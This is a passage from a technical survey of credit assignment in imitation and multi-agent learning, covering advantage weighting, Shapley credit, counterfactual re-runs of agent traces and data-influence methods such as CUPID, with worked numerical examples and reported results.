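The simple filter works best when the trained policy can produce new episodes. Wang and colleagues studied a policy that chooses from a fixed list, collects rewards, trains on its choices weighted by reward, and repeats. If each round fits the weighted data exactly, an option's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its average reward. After adding 1 to every score, the safe choice averages 2 and the gamble averages 1, so the odds of playing safe double each round and reach about 1,000 to 1 after ten. Wang and colleagues prove that the process reaches the best option even when each round fits the data only partly. Their proof assumes unlimited samples, positive average rewards and a single best option. It covers weighting by reward, but a filter that kept only the highest scores would still choose the gamble.

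Mathematics problems for language models come close to these conditions, because new attempts are easy to generate and a program can check the answers. Where no program can check them, a trained judge may be able to. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2026) argues that training a judge and then practising against it takes less data than training directly on recorded examples, if judging is easier than doing the task.

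Recordings of people usually allow only one round of filtering, since they won't repeat the task under the new policy. The filter is a reasonable choice if teams are small, luck has little effect on scores and many episodes pass the threshold. It may also be the only choice if everyone has a new identifier in each episode and their behaviour doesn't help identify them. If the same people appear in several different teams, the scores contain information about individuals that the filter doesn't use.

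## How can credit be given to single actions?

Neither an Exchange Value nor a filter on episodes can separate a person's good moves from their bad ones. Advantage weighting judges each recorded action separately, using three quantities:

- The value V(s) is the expected final score from situation s if everyone carries on as the demonstrators usually do.
- Q(s, a) is the expected final score if someone takes action a in that situation and everyone then carries on as usual.
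- The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For example, suppose we expect 0.3 more accidents at the junction before the film ends, but 0.5 if a driver cuts in now. Each accident counts as −1, so cutting in has an advantage of −0.2.

Nobody can observe these expectations, so the trainer estimates them with a critic, a model trained to predict the eventual score from a situation and the actions taken. The estimated advantages then become weights in behaviour cloning:

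L(π) = − Σ exp(A(s, a)/β) log π(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded action, and β is a positive number the trainer chooses. An action with an advantage of zero has weight 1. An action with an advantage of β counts 2.7 times as much, and one with an advantage of −β counts 0.37 times as much. A very large β gives plain cloning, while a very small β limits copying almost entirely to the best actions.

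The exponential comes from a compromise between doing well and staying close to the recordings. Let μ be the demonstrators' own policy, and suppose the trainer wants the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a | s) A(s, a) − β Σ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s)/μ(a | s) ]

in each situation. The second sum is zero when π equals μ and grows as they move apart. Setting the derivative to zero for each action gives π(a | s) proportional to μ(a | s) exp(A(s, a)/β). The recordings are already samples from μ, so cloning them with weights of exp(A/β) aims at exactly this policy. Wang and Zhan (2023), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Coupled Value Factorization*, use the same argument to train each member of a team.

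### Separating skill from luck

A good critic solves the problem that the gamble caused for outcome filtering. The safe choice averaged 1 and the gamble averaged 0, and demonstrators chose each equally often, so the value is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 for the safe choice and −0.5 for the gamble. With β = 0.5, the weighted clone plays safe 88% of the time, while a clone of the best 25 episodes always gambles.

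This works only if the critic averages over many similar attempts. If the trainer instead subtracts the value from each episode's actual score, a successful gamble, which scored 3, appears to have an advantage of 2.5 and gets a weight of 148. The clone then plays safe only 7% of the time.

Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, tested the approach on recordings that were mostly bad. The recordings came from single simulated robots, which received a reward at every step. The basic method copied an action only if its estimated advantage was positive. A second version also sampled high-advantage actions more often during training.

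| Task and recordings | Plain cloning | Positive advantages only | High advantages drawn more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 65 poor actions per expert one | 69 | 502 | 828 |
| Two-legged walker, poor actions only | 44 | 467 | 538 |
| Four-legged walker, 65 poor actions per expert one | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Four-legged walker, poor actions only | 101 | 393 | 746 |

The policies behind the "poor actions only" recordings all averaged below 400. The policies in the last column, which learned from those recordings, scored 538 and 746, so they outperformed every policy they had copied. They did so by combining good moments from different bad episodes.

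Grigsby and Qi used a cut-off at zero advantage because exponential weights were hard to tune. They tried nine versions of the weights on three tasks, and the version that scored highest on a walking task scored lowest on a hopping task, with 26 against the best version's 3,622. But in a typical task the critic gave more than half of the actions a negative advantage, and sometimes 90%, and many estimates were so close to zero that noise determined whether the action counted.

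### Weighting whole teams

The simplest way to use advantages with teams is to give every member the team's advantage. For A, B, C and D, the mean score is 5.5, so the pair AB has an advantage of 3.5 and CD has −3.5. The table shows each person's share of the training weight and the expected score of two copies under the same assumptions as before.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
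| 10 | 30% | 25% | 24% | 20% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 45% | 29% | 19% | 7% | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 6% | 0.1% | 8.9 |

With β = 2, D still supplies 7% of the training weight even though it adds nothing to any team. A smaller β almost eliminates D's share but can't raise A's above half, and neither can a stricter outcome filter.

### Revealing one member at a time

The trainer can separate A's contribution from D's by giving the critic their actions one at a time and recording how its forecast changes. Suppose each person's play is recognisable enough for the critic to predict from A's actions what A's teams usually score. Before the critic receives any actions, it forecasts the overall mean of 5.5. Adding A's actions raises the forecast to 7.67, the mean score of A's teams, and then adding D's lowers it to 6, the pair's actual score.

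| Order | A's advantage | D's advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then D | +2.17 | −1.67 | 0.5 |
| D, then A | +2.33 | −1.83 | 0.5 |

In general, the advantage of the m-th member is

Aₘ = Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The total is always the team's advantage, here 6 − 5.5, because the intermediate forecasts cancel out.

The calculation resembles a Shapley value for one order of arrival, except that a member whose actions the critic has not yet received counts as average rather than absent. The team therefore always has its full size, and the trainer doesn't need scores for single players or trios, which nobody recorded.

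The Shapley value would average each member's contribution over all the orders, giving A +2.25 and D −1.75. Four members can be ordered in 24 ways and ten in about 3.6 million, so most methods use a single order or a random sample. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sampling loses some of the Shapley value's properties, such as symmetry.

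The order chosen can affect which behavior a trainer copies. The next table shows the result of filtering all six episodes to keep only positive advantages.

| Order | Records kept | Expected score of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 3 from A, 3 from B, 1 from C | 8.3 |
| Reverse alphabetical | 3 from A, 1 from B | 10.5 |
| Average of both | 3 from A, 2 from B | 9.6 |

All three versions remove D completely, which the team-level weights never did. They differ over B and C because the critic compares the last member with the usual partners of whoever came before. In alphabetical order, C gets +0.33 for playing with A, whose partners add only 1.67 on average. In reverse order, C comes first and gets −0.5 because the critic compares C's teams with all teams.

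Another method, COMA, keeps everyone else's actions fixed and replaces one member's action with average behaviour. For the pair AD, this gives A +2.33 and D −1.67, as if each had come last. These credits add up to 0.67 instead of 0.5, and the mismatch can be much larger when members depend on each other. In an example from Zhao and Xie, three workers carry a fridge while a fourth does nothing. If the fridge can't move without all three, COMA may credit each of them with the whole job.

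Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, blends credit for the individual, the whole team and the subset of members whose actions seem most closely related. It outperformed earlier methods in StarCraft, but the policies in those tests could keep playing and learning. COMA's comparisons are riskier with old recordings, because replacing one person's action can create a combination that nobody tried. Revealing actions one at a time avoids this, because it requires forecasts only for combinations that occurred.

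### Splitting the reward with a learned network

An early system for finding good individual records inside bad teams was Shared Individual Trajectories, which Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It has three stages:

1. A network estimates each member's reward from what that member observed and did. Training adjusts it until a weighted sum of the members' rewards matches the team's reward at each step.
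2. The trainer adds up each member's estimated rewards over the episode. Records with high totals appear more often in training, and all members of the same type can learn from them.
3. Each member's policy learns by weighted cloning. The weights grow exponentially with Q, and shrink where several copies of the reward network disagree.

The weights in the third stage depend on Q rather than on the advantage, so they are larger for actions taken in promising situations as well as for actions that were better than usual.

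Tian and colleagues tested the system on teams that mixed random, half-trained and expert programs. On low-quality recordings from the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z, it scored 11.1, compared with 5.2 for ICQ, an earlier offline method, and 2.9 for cloning. On another map, where all the members of a team were equally skilled, the system only matched ICQ. This suggests the gain came from telling good members from bad ones.

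But the system received a team reward at every step. It had to divide each reward among the members, but it had far less need to work out which earlier action had produced it. A trainer who has only a final match result faces a much harder problem, so the 11.1 doesn't show how the method would perform with one score per episode.

### Credit-filtered tuning of robots

Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, came closer to that problem. They trained teams of two to four robot arms on tasks such as lifting a pot together or passing a microphone. Each arm's policy was a large network that turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. The reward was a small penalty for every step and a large one for failing, so it did not show which arm was at fault.

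The researchers first trained the policies on 50 expert demonstrations of each simulated task. They then ran the policies five times from each of 96 starting positions, and added human demonstrations only for positions where all five attempts failed. They trained a critic to predict the result from the actions of no arms, then one arm, then two, and so on, always adding the arms in the same order. Each arm's advantage was the change in the prediction when its actions were added. The researchers set an advantage threshold that kept about 5% of the data, added all of the human demonstrations unfiltered, and trained the policies further on the combined data.

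They prove that this kind of filtering can't lower the expected result if two assumptions hold:

- The critic's advantages are accurate in the situations that the new policy visits, and the new policy stays within the data that the filter kept.
- An action that passed the filter still has a non-negative expected advantage when the arms earlier in the order follow their new policies.

In the proof, the change in the expected result is proportional to the team's average advantage under the new policy, which is the sum of the arms' advantages. By assumption, none of these is negative on average. Xu and colleagues think the second assumption is plausible if training changes the policies only moderately. It would fail if, for example, one arm's grip was good only because its partner moved slowly, and the partner now moves fast. A filter that discards 95% of the data may well change the policies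 a lot.

The success rate rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points across eight simulated tasks and two underlying models. Part of this gain came from extra human demonstrations. On four harder tasks, success rose from 42.8% to 50.3% without the extra demonstrations and to 56.0% with them. Each task had 100 test runs, so the 7.5-point gain without them has a standard error of about 3.5 points and is probably real. On three tasks with two physical robots, the average gain was 34 points.

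Xu and colleagues argue that training on whole team episodes would reward flawed actions in successes and waste good actions in failures, but they did not compare filtering by arm with filtering by episode, so their claim is untested. The tuned policies had up to 480 new episodes per simulated task, and copying the successful ones might have helped as much. The direct evidence that the critic correctly identified the arm at fault consists of two examples. In both, the arm with the weaker grip had the lower advantage.

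### When the critic confuses correlation with cause

A critic learns what tends to precede a good score, which may not be what causes it. In the uneven sample, B and C played together three times and A played once with each of the others, so the mean score is 6.33. A did all the work in the AD episode, but A's advantage is +1.33 if A's actions are revealed first and zero if D's are. D never played with anyone else, so once D's actions are revealed, the critic can already forecast the score of 6, and A's actions add no information.

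The robots in Xu and colleagues' study mostly avoided this problem because each arm chose its own actions and the same team played throughout. But people choose their teammates and react to things the recording leaves out. If drivers brake hard when they spot a hazard that the camera misses, hard braking will precede many accidents, and the critic may give it a negative advantage even though it prevented worse ones. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes a related difficulty: policies that learn by playing generally struggle to distinguish a teammate's experiments from chance events.

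Bad actions can also distort a critic's forecasts when they are concentrated in a few situations. Grigsby and Qi tested this with a simulated car that has to gain speed to climb a hill. Their method worked when random actions outnumbered expert ones by nine to one, but failed when the nine were deliberately bad and turned the car back on its way up. They think repeated training on the same few situations inflated the critic's forecasts for those actions. Sampling high-advantage actions more often solved the problem in this case.

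### Combinations that nobody recorded

Critics are least reliable for actions outside the data. As Wang and Zhan explain, a critic can overestimate the results of such actions, and a policy that maximizes the critic's forecast will then choose them. Advantage-weighted cloning is safer because it copies only recorded actions. In a team, however, actions that were each recorded separately may never have been recorded together. Ten people with five possible actions each have almost ten million combinations in every situation, and the recordings will cover very few of them.

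*Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots get a reward only if they pick the same one of two apples. Suppose both robots go left in half of the recordings and right in the other half. Every episode succeeds, so every action has an advantage of zero and the weights don't favour either apple. If the trainer clones each robot's behaviour separately, the robots pick different apples in half of the episodes. With n robots, the chance that all of them pick the same apple is 2^(1−n), which is 0.2% for ten.

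Splitting the critic's forecast among the members doesn't help here. Wang and Zhan's method writes the team's forecast as

Q(team) = V(team) + Σ wᵢ (Qᵢ − Vᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ are never negative and Vᵢ is the best that member i can do. The team then does best when every member takes their own best action. For each robot, left and right are equally good, so this formula rates a mismatched pair as highly as a matching one. Qiao and colleagues instead model each robot's behaviour given the actions already chosen by the robots before it, which steers them all towards the same apple during training.

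### One score for thousands of actions

If forty drivers each make one decision a second for ten minutes, a single accident count covers 24,000 decisions. Suppose the counts have a standard deviation of 2 and a certain kind of lane change adds 0.01 accidents on average. The trainer would need roughly 80,000 episodes with that lane change and another 80,000 without it to bring the standard error of the estimated effect down to the size of the effect itself. A critic can reduce the number of episodes needed by pooling similar situations, but then its estimates depend on which situations it treats as similar.

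Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2026), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters in StarCraft battles where the only feedback was a win or a loss. Their method, IMAP, compares finished episodes and learns a reward for each step so that better episodes have higher totals. It can then give every team member either the same advantage or a separate one. The table shows win rates in percent for four of the nine scenarios.

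| Scenario | Final result used directly | Advantage-weighted cloning | IMAP, shared advantage | IMAP, separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 17.2 |

Learning a reward for each step helped far more than separating the members. Separate advantages added 0.5 to 3.7 points in all nine scenarios, but most of these gains are within the variation between training runs. Advantage-weighted cloning did worse than both versions of IMAP in every scenario. All of these policies could play new battles for 10 million steps, so a trainer with a fixed set of recordings would probably have more difficulty.

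Accurate forecasts of team scores don't guarantee accurate individual credit. In a small test with two agents and four decisions, Bui and colleagues altered a trained model so that each agent's credit changed while the team's estimated reward stayed the same. A trainer who checks the model only against team scores would not notice such an error.

### Language models as judges of credit

A language model can judge an action from a description of the task, without inferring the action's effect from thousands of scores. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a model compare the situations before and after an action from each team member's viewpoint. The instructions described the team's goal and told the model to assume that the teammate would act as well as possible. They then trained a scoring function on these comparisons and rewarded each member for the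 change in its score.

The researchers tested this on three small simulated tasks: pressing two switches to open a door, clearing rubble to reach injured people, and moving five pistons to push a ball. Policies trained on GPT-4o's judgments learned faster than those trained on the team reward. In the switch task, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, made too many errors to train a useful policy. With a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, the policy learned slowly when the researchers asked the model about each pair of situations once, but reached the best possible result when they asked twice.

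Asking the judge more than once helps because inconsistent answers partly cancel out, leaving a reward close to zero instead of a wrong one. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time. Repetition can't correct an error the judge makes every time, such as assuming that the member who moves most contributes most.

Judging long records of teamwork is harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, and the paper's best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Newer models may do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step within that agent's work. Such a judge might be useful for ranking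 demonstrators but not for weighting their actions. The benchmark also tests only whether a judge can find the earliest step whose error led to the failure, whereas advantage weighting requires a number for every action, including those in successful runs.

Language-model judges can already improve the choice of which whole runs to imitate. *ClawTrack* (2026) had a language model grade how well AI agents had worked through about 20,000 computing tasks, not only whether they had succeeded. Three models were then trained on the 5,000 runs with the highest grades. Given three attempts at each test task, they solved 10, 16 and 19 percentage points more tasks than the same models trained on 5,000 random successful runs. Because the grades applied to whole runs, a successful run with one bad step could still be selected. The experiment also did not test whether the judge could divide credit within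 a team.

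## Can credit be tested by experiment instead of inferred from past scores?

A critic estimates what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Sometimes a trainer can find out by experiment, repeating an episode with a single action changed and comparing the team scores to measure that action's effect. The trainer can also remove a demonstrator's records from the training data and retrain the policy. The change in the policy's success shows how useful those records are for training.

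### Repeating an episode with one action changed

Teams of language-model agents are much easier to restart than groups of human drivers. If the agents communicate only through text, a program can restore the text up to a certain message, replace that message and let the agents continue. Nobody can put forty drivers back where they were a second before a lane change, with the same intentions and no memory of what followed.

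Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method named C3. The trace is the full written record of a run. To find the credit for a message, C3 does the following:

1. It restores the trace to the point just before the message.
2. It has the same agent write several alternative messages.
3. After each alternative, it lets the remaining agents finish the task several times and averages the scores.
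4. It subtracts the average score of the other alternatives. The difference is the estimated advantage.

Suppose a planning agent writes four plans for a maths problem, and a second agent tries to solve the problem four times with each plan. The first plan leads to three correct answers, and the others lead to two, one and none. The first plan averages 0.75 and the others average 0.25, so the first plan's advantage is +0.5.

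Chen and colleagues call this credit exact if the trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. The trace can leave out a random event if the program redraws it with the same probabilities. But if an agent has changed a database outside the trace, restoring the trace's text does not undo the change, so the credit is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

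"Exact" here means that the errors average out to zero, not that a single estimate is precise. With n alternatives and c runs of each, the error variance is

σ²n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the score after a given message. If the team succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25, so four alternatives with four runs each give a standard error of 0.29. The first plan's lead of 0.5 could easily be luck.

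C3 also can't rank agents, because it compares each message with others by the same agent. Each agent's credits therefore average zero, even if the agent sabotages the team with every message. To learn whom to copy, a trainer would have to take the alternative messages from other demonstrators, much as the Exchange Value replaces one person with another.

### Measured and predicted credit

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic on a team in which one agent plans and another answers. They collected 500 planning decisions, with four plans for each decision and four runs of each plan. They trained the critic on 400 of the decisions and tested it on the other 100, using 16 new runs of each plan as the reference.

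C3's ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.29 for the critic's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two separate sets of 16 runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 could hardly have done better. The critic still did worse than C3 when trained on four times as much data. But C3 needed 16 new runs for every decision it judged, while the critic needed none. The critic was also a small model, and a larger one might predict better.

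Two agents were also the easiest case. Chen and colleagues split the runs in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 for three and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the real differences between messages almost disappeared, though the noise also roughly doubled between two agents and ten. In the team of ten, the first agent only restated the problem, and its choice of words hardly affected the final answer.

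The researchers then used the credits to train the two-agent team. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the team scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% after training with a shared team reward and 69.3% with a critic. These tests limited each message to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team scored 88.5% before training, 89.5% after training with C3, and 88.9% after training with the critic. Much of the gain under the shorter limit may therefore have come from learning to answer briefly.

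C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic-based method in the longer setting. It can reuse the beginning of a run, and it can use the same final scores for both agents. For example, two plans with four answers each require 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs, each with its own plan and answer, require 16.

### Removing a member

A related experiment deletes a member's work without replacing it. Suppose a team solves 20% of problems without a plan, 40% with the planner's worse plan and 60% with its better one. If the planner writes both equally often, replacing a plan with an average one gives the worse plan a credit of −10 points and the better plan +10. Deleting the plan gives credits of +20 and +40, because these include the value of having any plan. Deletion can also leave teammates in a situation they never normally face, such as an empty message where they expect instructions.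 Extra runs make the measurement more precise, but deletion still measures the value of having the agent present rather than the value of its choice.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses deletion to train teams in which a planner divides a question among workers that search for information. Its method, SHARP, masks one worker's part of a finished run and checks whether the answer is still correct. The worker's credit is the original score minus the score without that worker, so it can be 1, 0 or −1. The planner's credit depends on the average positive credit of its workers. Training combines these credits with a reward for the team's answer and another for using tools correctly.

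The method roughly approximates the Shapley value, because it compares the full team only with the team minus one worker. If two workers find the same essential fact, the team still succeeds when either one is removed, so both get zero credit. Their Shapley values would be 0.5 each if nobody else affected the outcome.

With the model Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81% for the best competing method, which gave every agent the same team reward. On one benchmark, FRAMES, the lead was only 0.19 points. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner, 48.0% with credit for the workers and 50.8% with both. After training, masking the workers' contributions one at a time indicated that about 13% helped and 4% did harm. The other 83% either did nothing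 useful or duplicated something the team already had.

### When a team reward pays for wrong claims

Sometimes a program can rescore a team with one member removed, without repeating the episode. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search software documentation for contradictions the researchers had planted. The team's answer was the combined list of its members' claims, so a program could score any subset of the team by leaving out the other members' claims.

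A run with four contradictions to find illustrates the problem with a shared reward. Each correct claim adds 0.25 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 0.0625. The team made two different correct claims and four wrong ones, so it scored 0.25.

| Member | Claims | Own score | Shared team reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two correct | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2 | One correct, also found by member 1, and one wrong | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
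| 3 | Three wrong | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

The shared reward gives member 3 as much credit as member 1, although the team would have scored higher without member 3. Rewarding each member with its own score fixes this but gives full credit twice for the contradiction that two members found. The Shapley value splits the credit for that contradiction and assigns the penalty for each wrong claim to the member who made it.

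He and colleagues then trained teams of four small agents with different rewards, using a score that combined accuracy with the number of contradictions found. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Claims that were correct | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3 | 6.2 |
| Each member's own score | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Shared team reward | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| Imitating successful attempts | 30.9 | 7.8 |
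| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 9.2 |

Agents trained to imitate successes, a form of outcome filtering, found more contradictions than untrained agents, but their claims were slightly less accurate. Shapley credit improved both measures, though the agents still missed more than 90% of the contradictions. The tests covered only 16 sets of documents.

Leaving out someone's claims doesn't show what the others would have claimed if they had never read that person's messages. He et al. partly allow for this by passing half of each claim's positive credit to the members whose messages it cites. Trainers could use the same approach with recordings of people if the team's result is a list of items that someone can check separately, such as errors found in a document, but not if it is a football score.

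### Predicting the score of a re-run

C3 has to score the end of every re-run, which is expensive if a person must grade the result or a robot must perform the task. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid the extra scoring by combining simulated continuations with a model of the team score. COSAC works as follows:

1. It runs the team many times, scores the results and sorts each agent's actions into types.
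2. It fits the score as a sum of amounts, one for each agent's type of action. This is the additive model again, with actions in place of people.
3. At each decision, it has the later agents continue both from the action taken and from alternatives, but does not score the results.
4. It uses the fitted model to predict the scores. The credit is the predicted score after the original action minus the average after the alternatives.

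The last step gives an agent credit for influencing its teammates as well as for its own work. If a clear plan makes the next agent choose a better type of solution, the plan gets credit for some of the improvement.

Deshmukh and colleagues first used an artificial game where they could calculate the true credits. For teams of 16, COSAC's mean squared error was about half of C3's and a thirtieth of the error from giving everyone the team reward. They then trained teams under each method with the same number of scored runs. The table gives the average shortfall from the best possible result, so lower is better.

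| Method | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.102 |

C3 did worst because its re-runs took up scored runs that the other methods used for further training. COSAC had an advantage only in the larger teams, and with two agents the shared reward did slightly better.

Like any additive model, this one misses actions that work only in combination. In a two-player game where the reward depended on whether the players' choices matched in a certain way, the additive version explained 18% of the variation in scores. Adding a term for each pair of actions raised this to 64%, but the number of terms grows quickly with team size.

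The results with language models are less certain. On ten science questions, a team rewarded for agreeing on the right answer averaged 0.721 over training with COSAC, 0.663 with a shared reward and 0.564 with C3. On ten programming tasks, a team of four averaged 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward. But one task accounted for 81% of that difference, and COSAC scored higher on only four tasks, tied on two and scored lower on four. The overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.051).

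### What replaces the re-run for people

None of these experiments used recordings of people. A trainer who has only recordings needs a critic or a simulation of the people, and the comparison between C3 and its critic is a reason to be cautious about using a critic. That critic learned from several alternatives at each decision and four endings for each, whereas a recording of a junction contains one action and one ending. A critic trained on such recordings might rank actions even less reliably, unless the effects of driving are easier to predict than the effects of a maths plan.

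The trainer could instead train models to imitate the demonstrators, restore a recorded situation in a simulator, change one action and let these clones continue. This measures how the clones react, which may differ from how the people would have reacted. If nobody in the recordings ever stopped to let a bus out, the clones' response to a driver who did would be a guess. The simulator also can't reproduce a pedestrian whom a van hid from the camera.

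A program can restore the state of a video game such as Overcooked exactly, but not what the human partner was planning. Simulated demonstrators can be restored along with the game, so the trainer can first test a critic or a set of clones on them, using true re-runs. A method that assigns credit badly in that test is unlikely to do better with people, though passing doesn't prove that the clones behave like the people they replace.

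### Removing a demonstrator's data

It is easier to test whether a person's records help the trained policy than whether the person helped their team, because the test only requires changing the training data, not rerunning past events. The direct test is to retrain the policy without those records and compare the results. Testing each of 100 demonstrators this way takes 100 extra training runs, or several times as many if results vary by chance between runs.

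Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They work in four steps:

1. Train the policy on everything. At the lowest loss, the demonstrations pull the policy's parameters (the numbers it has learned) in different directions, and the pulls cancel out.
2. Imagine giving one demonstration slightly less weight. Its pull weakens, so the parameters shift. The shift is smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply.
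3. Multiply the shift by the rate at which success changes with the parameters.
4. Scale the result up to the demonstration's full weight.

For N demonstrations, the estimated change in success from removing one is

(1/N) × ∇J · H⁻¹∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the slope of that demonstration's loss, H is the curvature of the total loss averaged over the demonstrations, and ∇J is the slope of expected success.

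In a simple example, a driving policy has one parameter, the gap it leaves to the car ahead. Four demonstrators leave gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 10 car lengths. If the loss is half the squared error, the policy learns their average, 4. Success falls by 5 percentage points for each extra car length, because other drivers cut in. For the demonstrator who leaves 10, ∇ℓ is 4 − 10 = −6, H is 1 and ∇J is −5. The formula predicts that removing that person would gain 7.5 points. Retraining without them would lower the gap to 2 and gain 10 points. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because removing a quarter of the data is a large change. With 100 demonstrators, the error would usually be much smaller.

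### From demonstrations to the robot's success

CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, uses trial runs to estimate how a real robot's success depends on the parameters, since nobody has a formula for it. Each attempt at the task scores +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in an attempt, CUPID estimates how much more likely that action would have been if a given demonstration had counted for more. It adds up these effects, multiplies the total by the attempt's score and averages the results over all attempts.

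Suppose extra weight on one demonstration raises this total by 0.2 for successful attempts and by 0.5 for failed ones. If half the attempts fail, the demonstration's influence is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15. The demonstration makes failure more likely on balance, so CUPID would put it near the bottom of the ranking.

The same calculation should work for a team of copies, with the team score in place of success or failure. It would value every individual record without dividing any recorded score among the original demonstrators. Agia and colleagues did not test this, since each of their policies worked alone.

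CUPID's clearest result came from a robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third lifted it, and all of them succeeded. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and always failed. A policy trained on the data CUPID chose succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. CUPID needed no successful attempts to find the problem, because it could trace the failures to the sliding demonstrations.

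In another task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally unless another book lay on top. The demonstrators had done nothing wrong, but in their combined recordings horizontal pulling usually happened in front of a white background, so the policy mistakenly learned to rely on the colour. It succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts. Using CUPID to remove half of the demonstrations raised this to 21 of 25.

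The benefit of removing demonstrations depends on the task. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while in another about 15% of the data was enough. Human ratings were also an imperfect guide to which demonstrations to keep. A rival method selected demonstrations with higher ratings, but policies trained on the ones CUPID selected did at least as well.

### Comparing with a few good examples

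*Quality over Quantity*, a 2026 follow-up by another group, replaces the trial runs with a small set of demonstrations already known to be good. It estimates how much each recorded action helps the policy predict the actions in that set. This avoids the risk of running an untested policy, but it measures resemblance to the chosen examples instead of success.

The method compares each recorded action with the most relevant action in the good set. The paper argues that averaging over the whole set adds noise, because an example of placing an object gives little information about how to grasp one. It criticises CUPID for this kind of averaging and shows that an averaging version of its own method does worse, but it does not test CUPID itself.

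In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, 99.4% of the actions the method selected came from successful ones. The trained policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, the corresponding success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. In most of these tests the method had to recognise failed demonstrations, and in the two described here the researchers told it how many successful ones to look for. That is an easier problem than CUPID's, in which every demonstration had succeeded.

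Selecting whole recordings worked better than selecting single actions. The highest-scoring actions included too many moments of grasping and too few of reaching for the object, which left gaps in what the policy learned. Advantage weighting could have the same problem if the highest-scoring actions all come from a few kinds of situation.

### When a brilliant player makes a bad teacher

The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. Suppose A takes a difficult shot that gains 8 points when it works and loses 4 when it fails. A succeeds five times in six, which adds an average of 6 points to any team. A robot that copies the shot has slower hands and succeeds only one time in four, so it loses an average of 1 point. B adds 3 points with simple passes, which the robot can copy perfectly.

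| Person | Points added by the person | Points added by a copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

Replacing A's shots with B's passes in the original matches would lower the team's score by 3 points on average, so re-running the matches would give A more credit. But a policy that imitates each of them half the time adds only 1 point, and removing A's records from the training data raises this to 3, so B is the better player to imitate even though A is the better teammate.

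In their terminal experiment, Yang, Tao and colleagues found a similar reversal with real models, where the strongest demonstrator produced the weakest learners. If a robot with faster hands could manage A's shot, removing A's records would be a mistake. The trainer therefore has to repeat the test after changing the learner or a large part of the data.

### Costs and limits

Re-runs take more computation as episodes get longer. For a chain of ten agents, testing four alternatives to every message with four runs each means generating 760 messages, compared with 10 in the original run. At the same rate, the 24,000 decisions in ten minutes of film from the junction would need 384,000 re-runs. A trainer could test only a sample of decisions, use the results to check a critic, and then use the critic to estimate credit for the rest.

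Calculating influence for a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 trial runs on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Agia and colleagues found that data chosen with a small policy also improved a much larger one, which could reduce the computation needed.

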